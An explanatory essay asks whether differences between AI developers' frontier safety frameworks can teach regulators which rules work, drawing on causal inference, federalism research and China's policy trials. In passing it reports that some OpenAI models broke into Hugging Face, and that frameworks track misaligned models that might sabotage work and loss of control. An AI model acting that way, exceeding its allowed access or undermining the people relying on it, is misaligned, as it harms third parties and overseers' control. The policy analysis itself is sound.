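# Do the Differences Between AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Work as Policy Experiments?

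## What are frontier safety frameworks, and why are they called policy experiments?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first developers to publish such documents did so voluntarily, and each wrote its own, so the rules differ from company to company. Some people who work on AI policy think regulators can learn from these differences by comparing the results of each developer's rules. This policy-laboratory claim borrows from an old argument about the American states.

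### What a framework contains

A framework usually starts from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. The three most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection. Staff then run evaluations, which are tests that measure how close a model is to the threshold.

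If a model comes too close to a capability threshold, the framework requires the developer to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Others, such as filters and limits on who gets access, make a released model harder to misuse. Most frameworks also set conditions for halting release or further development when the safeguards are not ready, and include governance provisions on who oversees the process and how the company may change the framework.

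For example, Anthropic's rule on weapons, as it stood in 2025, addressed the threat that a model could coach people through work they could not do alone. Anthropic set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. To see how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to the threshold, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

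A model that crossed the threshold needed a stricter set of protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3. The company built classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. In May 2025 it switched on the full set of protections for the relevant models. If they had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to pause development and deployment, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. They also point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

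Deciding whether a test result should trigger safeguards proved to be the hard step. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the rewrite, Anthropic reported that models had clearly approached its thresholds but that staff were unsure whether they had passed them. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not provide a strong argument that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, in part because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. In unclear cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, so in practice the decision depended on judgement, although the rule reads as if the trigger were automatic.

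Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some work after that assessment, and that many research jobs were still waiting for a tougher security standard later in the month. It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, because OpenAI had also just disclosed that other models of its own had broken into Hugging Face, a company that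 hosts AI models. That break-in alone would have been reason to stop and tighten security.

The frameworks tend to be least detailed on governance. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Few developers go so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It finds that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

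### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It had worked on the document with METR, then called ARC Evals, which published a general proposal later that month, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In that proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR asked developers to specify which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections they needed, how they would catch early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that they kept their commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks in the following months, which Anthropic credits to its own example. The timing is consistent with that claim, but METR was also consulting with several parties at the time.

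Governments then made the practice close to an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the commitments and the companies that joined later, of which METR counts four. Each signatory promised to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable". According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

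By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026.

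The number of frameworks matters less than it did, because the documents keep changing and some companies have more than one. A later copy of METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. It also judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth", as some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties alongside its older voluntary document, and Anthropic has made a similar split, so anyone comparing the companies has to choose which document to use.

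### Where the language of experiment comes from

In 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing a law that required a licence to sell ice. A licensed seller had sued a competitor, Ernest Liebmann, for selling it without one, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens choose, and may "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". He was arguing that judges should leave such questions to legislatures, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*. Ballotpedia's *Laboratories of democracy* traces the phrase "laboratories of democracy" to the dissent, but the phrase is a paraphrase, and the passage itself has only the singular "laboratory".

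In that sentence, Brandeis was defending a state's freedom to experiment, and he did not explain how other states would learn whether an experiment had succeeded. He also assumed that a failed experiment would affect only the state that chose it. A state's voters choose its laws and live with most of the results, but an AI developer chooses its own framework, and a failure may harm people in other countries who had no say in it.

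Writers on AI policy also use the language of experiments, mostly for laws rather than for company rules. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study of AI-made material in American elections, describes states as "laboratories" that adopt one another's successful regulations, and treats differences between state disclosure laws as a chance to see what such laws achieve. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) refer to "California's experiment in frontier AI governance", meaning Senate Bill 53, the 2025 state law that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They argue that policymakers face a dilemma, since acting early may lock in a rule that does not work and acting late may leave people exposed. California responded with a law that makes companies produce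 evidence for later laws.

METR was the first to claim, before that law existed, that companies' own frameworks can serve a similar purpose. Its 2023 proposal called voluntary policies a "testbed" for later regulation. In the process it described, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would compare, criticise and stress-test the policies, while developers learned from experience which details caused trouble. Regulators would then have tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers impose on themselves. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called them a first step. In October 2023, METR revised the page's disclaimer that they are no substitute for regulation to its present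 form, after readers worried that the text implied the opposite.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind the proposal, argued the point at more length in 2023. He doubted that voluntary policies would ever be universal or have adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer. But he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, because they would give lawmakers information about existing practice, which can inform or justify a rule, and a clear path for improving rules step by step. He said he would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder. One reader warned in reply that governments would take over a scheme that companies had invented while ignoring established methods of risk management, and that the result would look like safety without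 providing it.

Anthropic went furthest in proposing that these policies become law. In late 2024, in *The case for targeted regulation*, it called policies like its own a "prototype" for regulation and proposed that governments require every developer to have and publish one. Officials could then compare the policies, learn from the best practices as they emerged, and hold to account any company that fell obviously below them. Anthropic has an interest here, since it would have to change little to comply with a law modelled on its own policy. It conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any company followed its own policy.

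### Three claims of different strength

People who call the frameworks experiments may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed for each is very different.

The weakest claim is that regulators can learn from the frameworks what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to publishing detailed thresholds or hiring outside auditors, it becomes harder for the others to call the same step impractical. A single case can show that a step is feasible, without a comparison group. Anthropic, for example, reports that it put the safeguards for its weapons rule in place alone and at reasonable cost. Frameworks can also show what is not yet feasible. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest grade of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". However, a written commitment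 is weaker evidence of feasibility than a working safeguard, and a small company may not be able to afford what a large one can.

A stronger version of the claim is that regulators can learn which rules are better, which requires a comparison and an agreed measure of "better". For instance, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons refers to meaningful help for a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 wording had no such baseline. To find out which would catch a dangerous model sooner, someone would have to apply both to the same models and check the answers against other evidence. The comparison and criticism that METR had in mind produces useful expert opinion on such questions, but not test results.

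The strongest version of the claim is that regulators can learn which rules reduce the risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than one billion dollars in damage, the threshold in Senate Bill 53. METR expected that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce this risk, and Christiano guessed that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut it tenfold. Both forecasts were based on reasoning about how the rules ought to work. Testing them would require knowing how much risk the same companies would have run without the rules.

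Each version therefore needs a separate test, and showing that a rule is feasible is not evidence for the other two. The main doubts concern the stronger versions, because only about a dozen developers have frameworks, they differ in much besides their rules, they influence one another, and no AI catastrophe has yet happened that could help distinguish good rules from bad ones. Even the modest version faces a problem that Stelling and colleagues describe, which is that commitments are so vague that outsiders often cannot determine whether a company has kept them.

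## What makes differences in policy informative?

To learn which rules are better, or which reduce the risk of catastrophe, regulators have to compare developers. The comparison helps only if the difference in two developers' results comes from their policies and not from something else about the companies. That is hard to establish because no one can observe the results each developer would have had under the other's policy.

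### The outcome nobody sees

Let Y be an outcome that a regulator cares about, such as the number of times in a year that people use a company's model to cause serious harm. Y(A) is the outcome if the company works under policy A, and Y(B) is the outcome for the same company in the same year under policy B. The effect of A instead of B is Y(A) − Y(B). If a company would have 3 incidents under a strict policy and 5 under a lax one, the effect of the strict policy is −2, so it prevents two incidents.

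But the company goes through the year only once. If it adopts the strict policy, observers can count the 3 incidents but will never see the 5. The 5 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same company at the same time under the other policy. An evaluator has to estimate it, and the obvious way is to look at a different company that chose policy B.

Suppose that developer 1 has policy A and developer 2 has policy B. The gap between them splits into two parts:

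Y₁(A) − Y₂(B) = [Y₁(A) − Y₁(B)] + [Y₁(B) − Y₂(B)]

The unseen number, Y₁(B), appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels out and the equation always holds. The left-hand bracket is the policy's effect on developer 1, which is what the regulator wants to know. The right-hand bracket is the gap that would exist between the two companies even if both had policy B. Suppose developer 2, which has a bigger and rowdier user base, has 9 incidents under its lax policy. The observed gap is 3 − 9 = −6. The policy accounts for −2 of it and differences between the companies for −4, so the strict policy looks three times as effective as it is. The two observed figures, 3 and 9, aren't enough to work out this split.

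### What a fair comparison needs

An evaluator can attribute a difference in outcomes between companies to their policies only if six conditions hold. The policies must differ in known ways, and the companies must carry them out. Someone must measure the outcome in the same way for each company. The companies must be comparable, or the evaluator must know why each chose its policy. One company's policy must have little effect on another's results. Finally, there must be enough cases to average out chance differences.

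Known differences matter because an evaluator can attribute better results only to policy differences they can describe. For example, policy A might require an outside audit, a longer testing period and tighter access limits, while policy B requires none of these. If the company with policy A does better, the evaluator learns that the three requirements together may be worthwhile, but not whether the audit was worth its cost.

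For the differences to be informative, companies also have to do what their frameworks say. A company might promise to test every model before release but skip the tests when a launch runs late, while a rival makes no such promise and tests anyway. An evaluator who classifies the two by their frameworks would put both in the wrong group, and might conclude that testing doesn't help even though the company that tested had the better record.

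Outcomes can be compared across companies only if the companies define and count them the same way and the counts are divided by a measure of size or activity. If one company logs every attempt at misuse and another logs only those that ended in harm, their totals are not comparable.

A confounder is something other than the policy that differs between the companies and also affects the result. For instance, a company that sells mainly to banks and hospitals may have strict rules because its customers demand them. It would have few incidents under almost any rules, because those customers check who their staff are, while a rival with a free chatbot for the general public would have more. The type of customer affects both the rules and the number of incidents, so an evaluator who overlooks it will attribute the difference in incidents to the rules.

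Knowing why companies chose their policies can sometimes get around this problem. If an insurer required a strict filter from every client with revenue above some threshold, companies just above and just below it would be similar except for the filter. Assigning policies at random solves the problem more thoroughly, because then nothing about the companies affects which policy they get.

Writing Y₁(A) also assumes that developer 1's result depends only on its own policy. Spillover, where one developer's policy affects another's conduct or risk, breaks that assumption. Suppose two companies each have 10 incidents a year, and one introduces a filter that stops all 10 of its own. Six of the ten people it turned away succeed at the rival instead, so the first company now has 0 incidents and the rival has 16. That gap of 16 overstates both the drop in the first company's incidents, which is 10,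 and the drop in the total, which is only 4. Spillover can also hide an effect. If the rival copies the filter within a month and it works equally well there, both companies end up near zero with no difference between them, although the filter is preventing nearly 20 incidents a year.

The number of incidents at one company in one year depends a lot on luck. If a policy leads to an average of two incidents a year, and incidents occur independently, about one year in seven will have none and about one in seven will have four or more. Watching for longer reduces this noise, but not the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as good or bad management. An evaluator needs to observe more companies to reduce that effect.

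A comparison that fails one of these tests may still be somewhat useful if the evaluator knows the direction of the error. For example, if one company searches harder for incidents than another but reports fewer, the difference in effort cannot explain its lower count.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, developer A has a strict policy, 10 million users and 2 reported incidents in a year, while developer B has a lax policy, 40 million users and 8 reported incidents. Both have 0.2 reported incidents per million users, even though B's raw count is four times A's, so the strict policy seems to have made no difference.

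Now suppose that A detects 80% of its incidents and B detects 40%. Dividing each company's reports by its detection rate gives 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 actual incidents for A and 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 for B. That is 0.25 incidents per million users for A and 0.5 for B, so B's incident rate is twice A's.

| | Developer A (strict) | Developer B (lax) | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 40 million | |
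| Reported incidents | 2 | 8 | four times worse |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.2 | equal |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 40% | |
| Actual incidents | 2.5 | 20 | eight times worse |
| Actual incidents per million users | 0.25 | 0.5 | twice as bad |

The ranking of the two developers depends on their detection rates. If A found 40% of incidents and B 80%, instead of the other way round, A would have 0.5 actual incidents per million users and B 0.25, and A, the strict developer, would be the worse one. The companies may not know their detection rates, since they cannot count the incidents they missed, but they could estimate them by staging fake incidents and seeing how many their monitors catch. Detection is also likely to depend on the policy, because a strict policy will usually require more monitoring. A regulator who relied on reported incidents would then penalise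 the companies that monitor most closely.

The choice of denominator can matter just as much. If each of A's users holds thirty conversations a month and each of B's holds one, B is sixty times as bad per conversation. Some harms are better measured per developer-year (one developer operating for one year) than per user. For example, the chance that someone steals a model's weights depends more on the company's security than on its popularity.

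Even with the right detection rates and denominator, a finding that one company is "twice as bad" as the other would not by itself show that its policy is worse, because B's users may differ from A's in ways unrelated to the rules. The figures are also fragile, because one fewer report at A would have halved its reported rate.

### Why governments experiment too little

Researchers have studied the American states and other governments as laboratories for decades, and some of their results bear on companies.

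Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, made the most direct case for experimenting with policy. He argues that a policy produces both immediate results and information about what to do later. When a government can reverse a risky policy, it can limit its losses by dropping the policy if it fails, and it may benefit indefinitely if the policy succeeds. In his main example, the existing policy yields $50 a year for certain. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing, for an average of $24 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, keeping the old policy forever is worth $500. Trying the new one for a year, and going back if it fails, is worth about $585, even though the new policy is riskier and has a lower average return.

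Two changes to the example reverse the result, and both matter for AI. If officials need four years to find out whether the new policy works, the value of trying it falls to just under $500, and they should not try it. Waiting is also better if officials cannot undo the new policy but would learn whether it works without introducing it. In a version of the example where the new policy has a 60% chance of success, adopting it at once is worth $700 and waiting a year is worth about $870.

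Listokin distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm. A huge financial loss can be catastrophic but temporary, whereas the extinction of a species is permanent even if few people would call it a catastrophe. He argues that a catastrophe a society can recover from makes a policy less attractive but does not reduce the value of learning from the policy. The threshold in Senate Bill 53 covers both kinds of harm, since it includes 50 deaths, which are irreversible, and a billion dollars in damage, from which a country may recover.

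A trial is worth more when there are several governments, because the others can copy a success and avoid a failure. Listokin says this requires that a policy has related effects in different places, that different authorities govern those places, that the effects are observable, and that policymakers care about what happens in all of them. He then lowers the new policy's chance of success to 8%. Trying it is now worth about $495 to a single state, slightly less than the $500 from doing nothing. But a second state that watches for a year, and copies the policy if it succeeds, can expect about $550. On average, the two states do better than if neither had tried the policy.

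By the same arithmetic, the two states together gain from the trial but the one that runs it loses, so each would rather watch the other run it. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, was the first to analyse this formally. The politicians in her model want to be re-elected, and they gain little from taking a risk when their neighbours can get the benefits without taking it. She concluded, in a line Listokin quotes, that "few useful experiments will be carried out" by state and local governments. Listokin thought federal grants to states that innovate might help.

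Free-riding also affects which policies governments choose to try. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modelled two districts that want slightly different policies, for example a more or less market-based health reform. Each district picks a policy, decides whether to pay for an experiment that may improve it, sees the results of any experiments, and then keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbour's. A district is worse off if its final policy is far from the one it wanted.

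Two districts do best overall when each moves its experiment some way towards the other's preferences, so that a success is useful to both. But a district that fears its neighbour will copy it instead of experimenting may choose a policy the neighbour dislikes, which forces the neighbour to run its own experiment. Suppose that the districts' preferred policies are 0.5 apart on some scale, that an experiment costs 0.3 and has an even chance of success, that a success is worth 1, and that a district's loss from a policy is half the square of the policy's distance from its ideal. Under the formulas in Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper, the efficient experiments would be 0.25 apart, but the districts would choose experiments 0.8 apart, which is further apart than their preferred policies.

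How much the districts differ matters too. If they are very alike, only one experiments and the other copies. If they are very different, both experiment but neither can use the other's results. Moderately different districts together do better than identical ones would, provided that experiments are cheap enough. Callander and Harstad criticize Brandeis for overlooking that a state's experiment might bring the rest of the country no benefit as well as no risk.

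Their remedy is a central government that lets the districts experiment and later imposes one of their policies on both. Callander described it to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) as a "clumsy central government" that cannot dictate much but can nudge the states in the same direction. The districts compete in a tournament, each trying to make its own policy the common one. In the model, this can draw their policies together, because a policy close to the centre of opinion is more likely to win. The tournament also gives a district more reason to experiment when its neighbour's experiment will probably fail, and less when it will probably succeed.

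Listokin's model and Callander and Harstad's model both assume that once someone has tried a policy, everybody can see whether it worked. The two-developer example puts this assumption in doubt. The models' conclusions about who will run experiments and what the experiments are worth depend on governments being able to read the results.

There is less evidence that governments learn from one another than the popularity of the laboratory metaphor suggests. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The two models produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence of policies spreading could have come from governments acting independently. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What*, thought this assessment of the field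 might be too pessimistic, but agreed that research had not provided compelling support for learning. He suspected that scholars had been looking for the wrong lesson, because governments may pay at least as much attention to how a reform affects the politicians who pass it as to how it affects the public. Similarly, if several AI developers adopt the same safeguard, they may have learned from one another, or each may have run into the same problem.

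### What went wrong in China's policy trials

Since the 1980s, China's ministries have deliberately experimented with new policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them to the whole country. The central government coordinates these trials, which fits the argument in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) that policy variation does not require decentralisation, since a central government can vary policy between regions itself.

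In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 separate trials, run by 98 ministries and commissions. About 54% of the trials that had ended led to a national policy. They also examined whether the trials gave the government accurate information and found three problems, which the version published in 2025 also reports.

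The places chosen for the trials were not representative. The body that oversees many of the trials says they should be, because the aim is to learn something that applies nationally. Wang and Yang compared income per head in the chosen places with income in the others in the year before each trial. The chosen places were richer in 80.7% of the trials, and the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5%. This was partly because officials with careers ahead of them sought trials out. Officials who took part in a successful trial had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while those in unsuccessful trials had no such advantage. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more trials to a province when their minister had previously worked there. Trials that invited places to volunteer were less representative than those for which the central government assigned the sites.

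Officials also tried harder than usual during the trials. Wang and Yang found that a trial raised a county's spending in the policy area being tested by about 5%, compared with other policy areas, counties and years. The increase was larger where the local leader had more to gain from promotion. When a policy later went national, the counties that had not been in the trial did not raise their spending in the same way. The trial results therefore reflected both the policy and extra effort that the rest of the country did not make.

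The central government then misread the results, apparently crediting policies with the effects of local money and ambition. Wang and Yang showed this by looking at local advantages unrelated to the policy under trial. Some counties earned a windfall from selling land for development because they had suitable terrain and interest rates happened to be favourable. If such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader that raised career incentives by one standard deviation made it 7.1 points more likely.

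A reform of county finances in China shows how much the choice of trial sites can matter. Between 2003 and 2013 more than 1,100 counties took part, at first mostly richer ones. The reform made richer counties grow faster, but poorer ones did worse. When Wang and Yang projected the effect for every county, the gains and losses cancelled out. A government that stopped after the early rounds would have seen only the gains. Across all the policies that went national, the effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than inside them.

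Wang and Yang did not ask whether China would have done better without trials, and their data leave out local initiatives that never won central approval. The pattern is also not universal, since they cite research that found little favourable selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies. They argue that federal systems usually experiment too little, whereas competition for promotion in China may produce too much experimentation. That may be changing. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), which uses millions of policy documents from 2004 to 2020, reports that tighter central control after 2013 has reduced local adaptation.

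### From governments to companies

Free-riding is likely among AI developers too, because when one company pays to develop a filter or a test, others can copy it. The company can protect itself by keeping the details secret, which a legislature that passes a public law can hardly do. Secrecy helps the company recover the cost of an experiment, but it makes it harder for a regulator to learn from the results. In Listokin's example, the state that tries a bad policy bears the consequences. A developer that tries a lax policy saves money immediately, and if the policy fails, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Developers therefore have the least reason to experiment with strict, expensive policies.

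Spillovers are probably worse among companies than among states. Callander and Harstad assume that nobody moves between districts, which is reasonable for a health reform. But people can switch chatbots in a minute, and those who want a model's help to do harm have the strongest reason to. The tournament, however, applies well to companies. A developer that expects regulation has a reason to write a framework that lawmakers will want to adopt, as Anthropic's proposal to use its own policy as a prototype suggests. If frameworks converge for that reason, each developer can make more use of the others' experience, but regulators have fewer differences to learn from.

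No central authority assigns frameworks to developers, so in Wang and Yang's terms every developer is a volunteer. Selection bias is therefore a serious worry, though its direction is less clear than in China. Strict rules will look better than they are if the most careful companies write the strictest ones, and worse than they are if the companies with the most dangerous models do so because they need them most.

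Extra effort is easier to predict. Developers do not share provincial officials' career incentives, but a company that hopes its own rules will become law wants to show that they are workable and cheap, and it may put its best people on them. Anthropic reports that it introduced its weapons safeguards at reasonable cost. Even if that is accurate, it could be a poor guide to what happens when a law requires the same safeguards of a company that never wanted them. The 74% figure does not apply to AI developers, since it describes the growth of Chinese localities.

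Lawmakers could also repeat Beijing's mistake of crediting a policy for results that had another cause. A company whose models lag behind its rivals' has the equivalent of a land windfall, because it has few dangerous incidents whatever its rules. Someone who looked only at its record might conclude that its framework works. Wang and Yang could detect such errors because they had data on hundreds of trials and thousands of places, and an outcome that statisticians measure every year. A regulator comparing frontier developers has far less data.

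## How much do the frameworks differ?

One way to check whether two companies' frameworks differ in practice is to ask whether they would lead the companies to treat the same model differently. If both companies would add the same filters and delay release for the same reason, the regulator has nothing to compare, even if the frameworks are worded differently.

### What the twelve frameworks share

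METR's first comparison, in August 2024, listed what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. By December 2025, METR was checking twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
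| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Most of the missing elements are in a few companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements, so this table shows no difference between them. Amazon lacks one element, while Magic has seven, xAI has six, Nvidia and Naver have five each, and Cohere has four. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks also have a different aim, since METR notes that they emphasise risks in particular domains and not only catastrophes.

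METR's method makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. Its list of elements comes from what the first three frameworks had in common, so it would leave out anything new that a company invented. The table also records only whether an element appears, not how firmly the company commits to it.

Some entries are out of date. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which still held the pause commitment that the company dropped in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, and some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. If nothing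 else had changed, counting only unconditional promises would now give eight companies with conditions for halting deployment and seven with conditions for halting development.

The risks that the frameworks cover have also changed. In December 2025 Anthropic's policy covered weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations. It now leaves out cyber operations and includes misaligned AI systems, meaning models that might sabotage the work of a company or government that relies on them. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its newer governance framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Both companies have moved closer to Google DeepMind, which already covered manipulation and misalignment in 2025.

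OpenAI is also rewriting its older document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed Astra's approach to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the same threshold names in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated a model built for vetted security researchers Critical, while its predecessor was rated High.

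### Three approaches to cyber risk

The leading companies' frameworks differ most clearly on cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic side by side.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can attack many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold describes a result. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy it wrote that help with sophisticated attacks could pose serious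 risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and in version 3.0 it dropped the category. It still evaluates cyber abilities, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

The same ability can lead to very different amounts of expected harm, depending on how many attacks people attempt. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with some method, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that automates the attack might raise the success rate to 4%, which would add $20 million. If it also led to fifty times as many attempts, it would add nearly $2 billion. OpenAI's staff could rate the model High in both cases, because they only need to show that it can automate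 the attack. Google DeepMind's staff would also have to forecast how many people would use it.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Testers can check before release whether a model meets a threshold based on ability, while a threshold based on estimated harm is closer to what a regulator cares about but depends on guesses about attackers. Anterola and colleagues still think the two companies' thresholds describe roughly the same harm and that a common version is feasible. But neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

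In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and need stronger safeguards. If Google DeepMind had built the same model, it would have had no second, stricter cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic's policy would not have required anything specific to cyber risk.

OpenAI's two documents also differ slightly from each other. In its governance framework, the top tier for cyber offence repeats the Critical threshold word for word, but the tier below adds to the High threshold a condition that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". It is unclear whether a model that mainly helped large criminal groups would qualify for that tier.

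### Biological weapons and automated research

The companies agree much more on biological weapons. The table shows the threshold at which each company becomes concerned about help for non-experts. Anthropic's wording is from July 2026, and the rest is from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
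| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft (High) | A medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | None |
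| Meta | People of low or moderate skill | Carry out the complex work behind known weapons of medium impact | None |
| Magic | A non-expert | Make a viable pandemic agent | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | None |

Most of these rules describe almost the same kind of user. A model that could help a science graduate make and spread a dangerous known pathogen would probably trigger all of them, although Google DeepMind would first have to estimate the harm. The two stated baselines are also similar, since both refer to a time before people could ask a chatbot for help.

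The companies differ more on new weapons. Anthropic's threshold covers weapons that could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, it would otherwise need. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or that can complete the whole production of a regulated agent without human help. A model that could run a laboratory and make a known pathogen by itself would therefore be Critical at OpenAI but would not meet Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's threshold is recent, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research.

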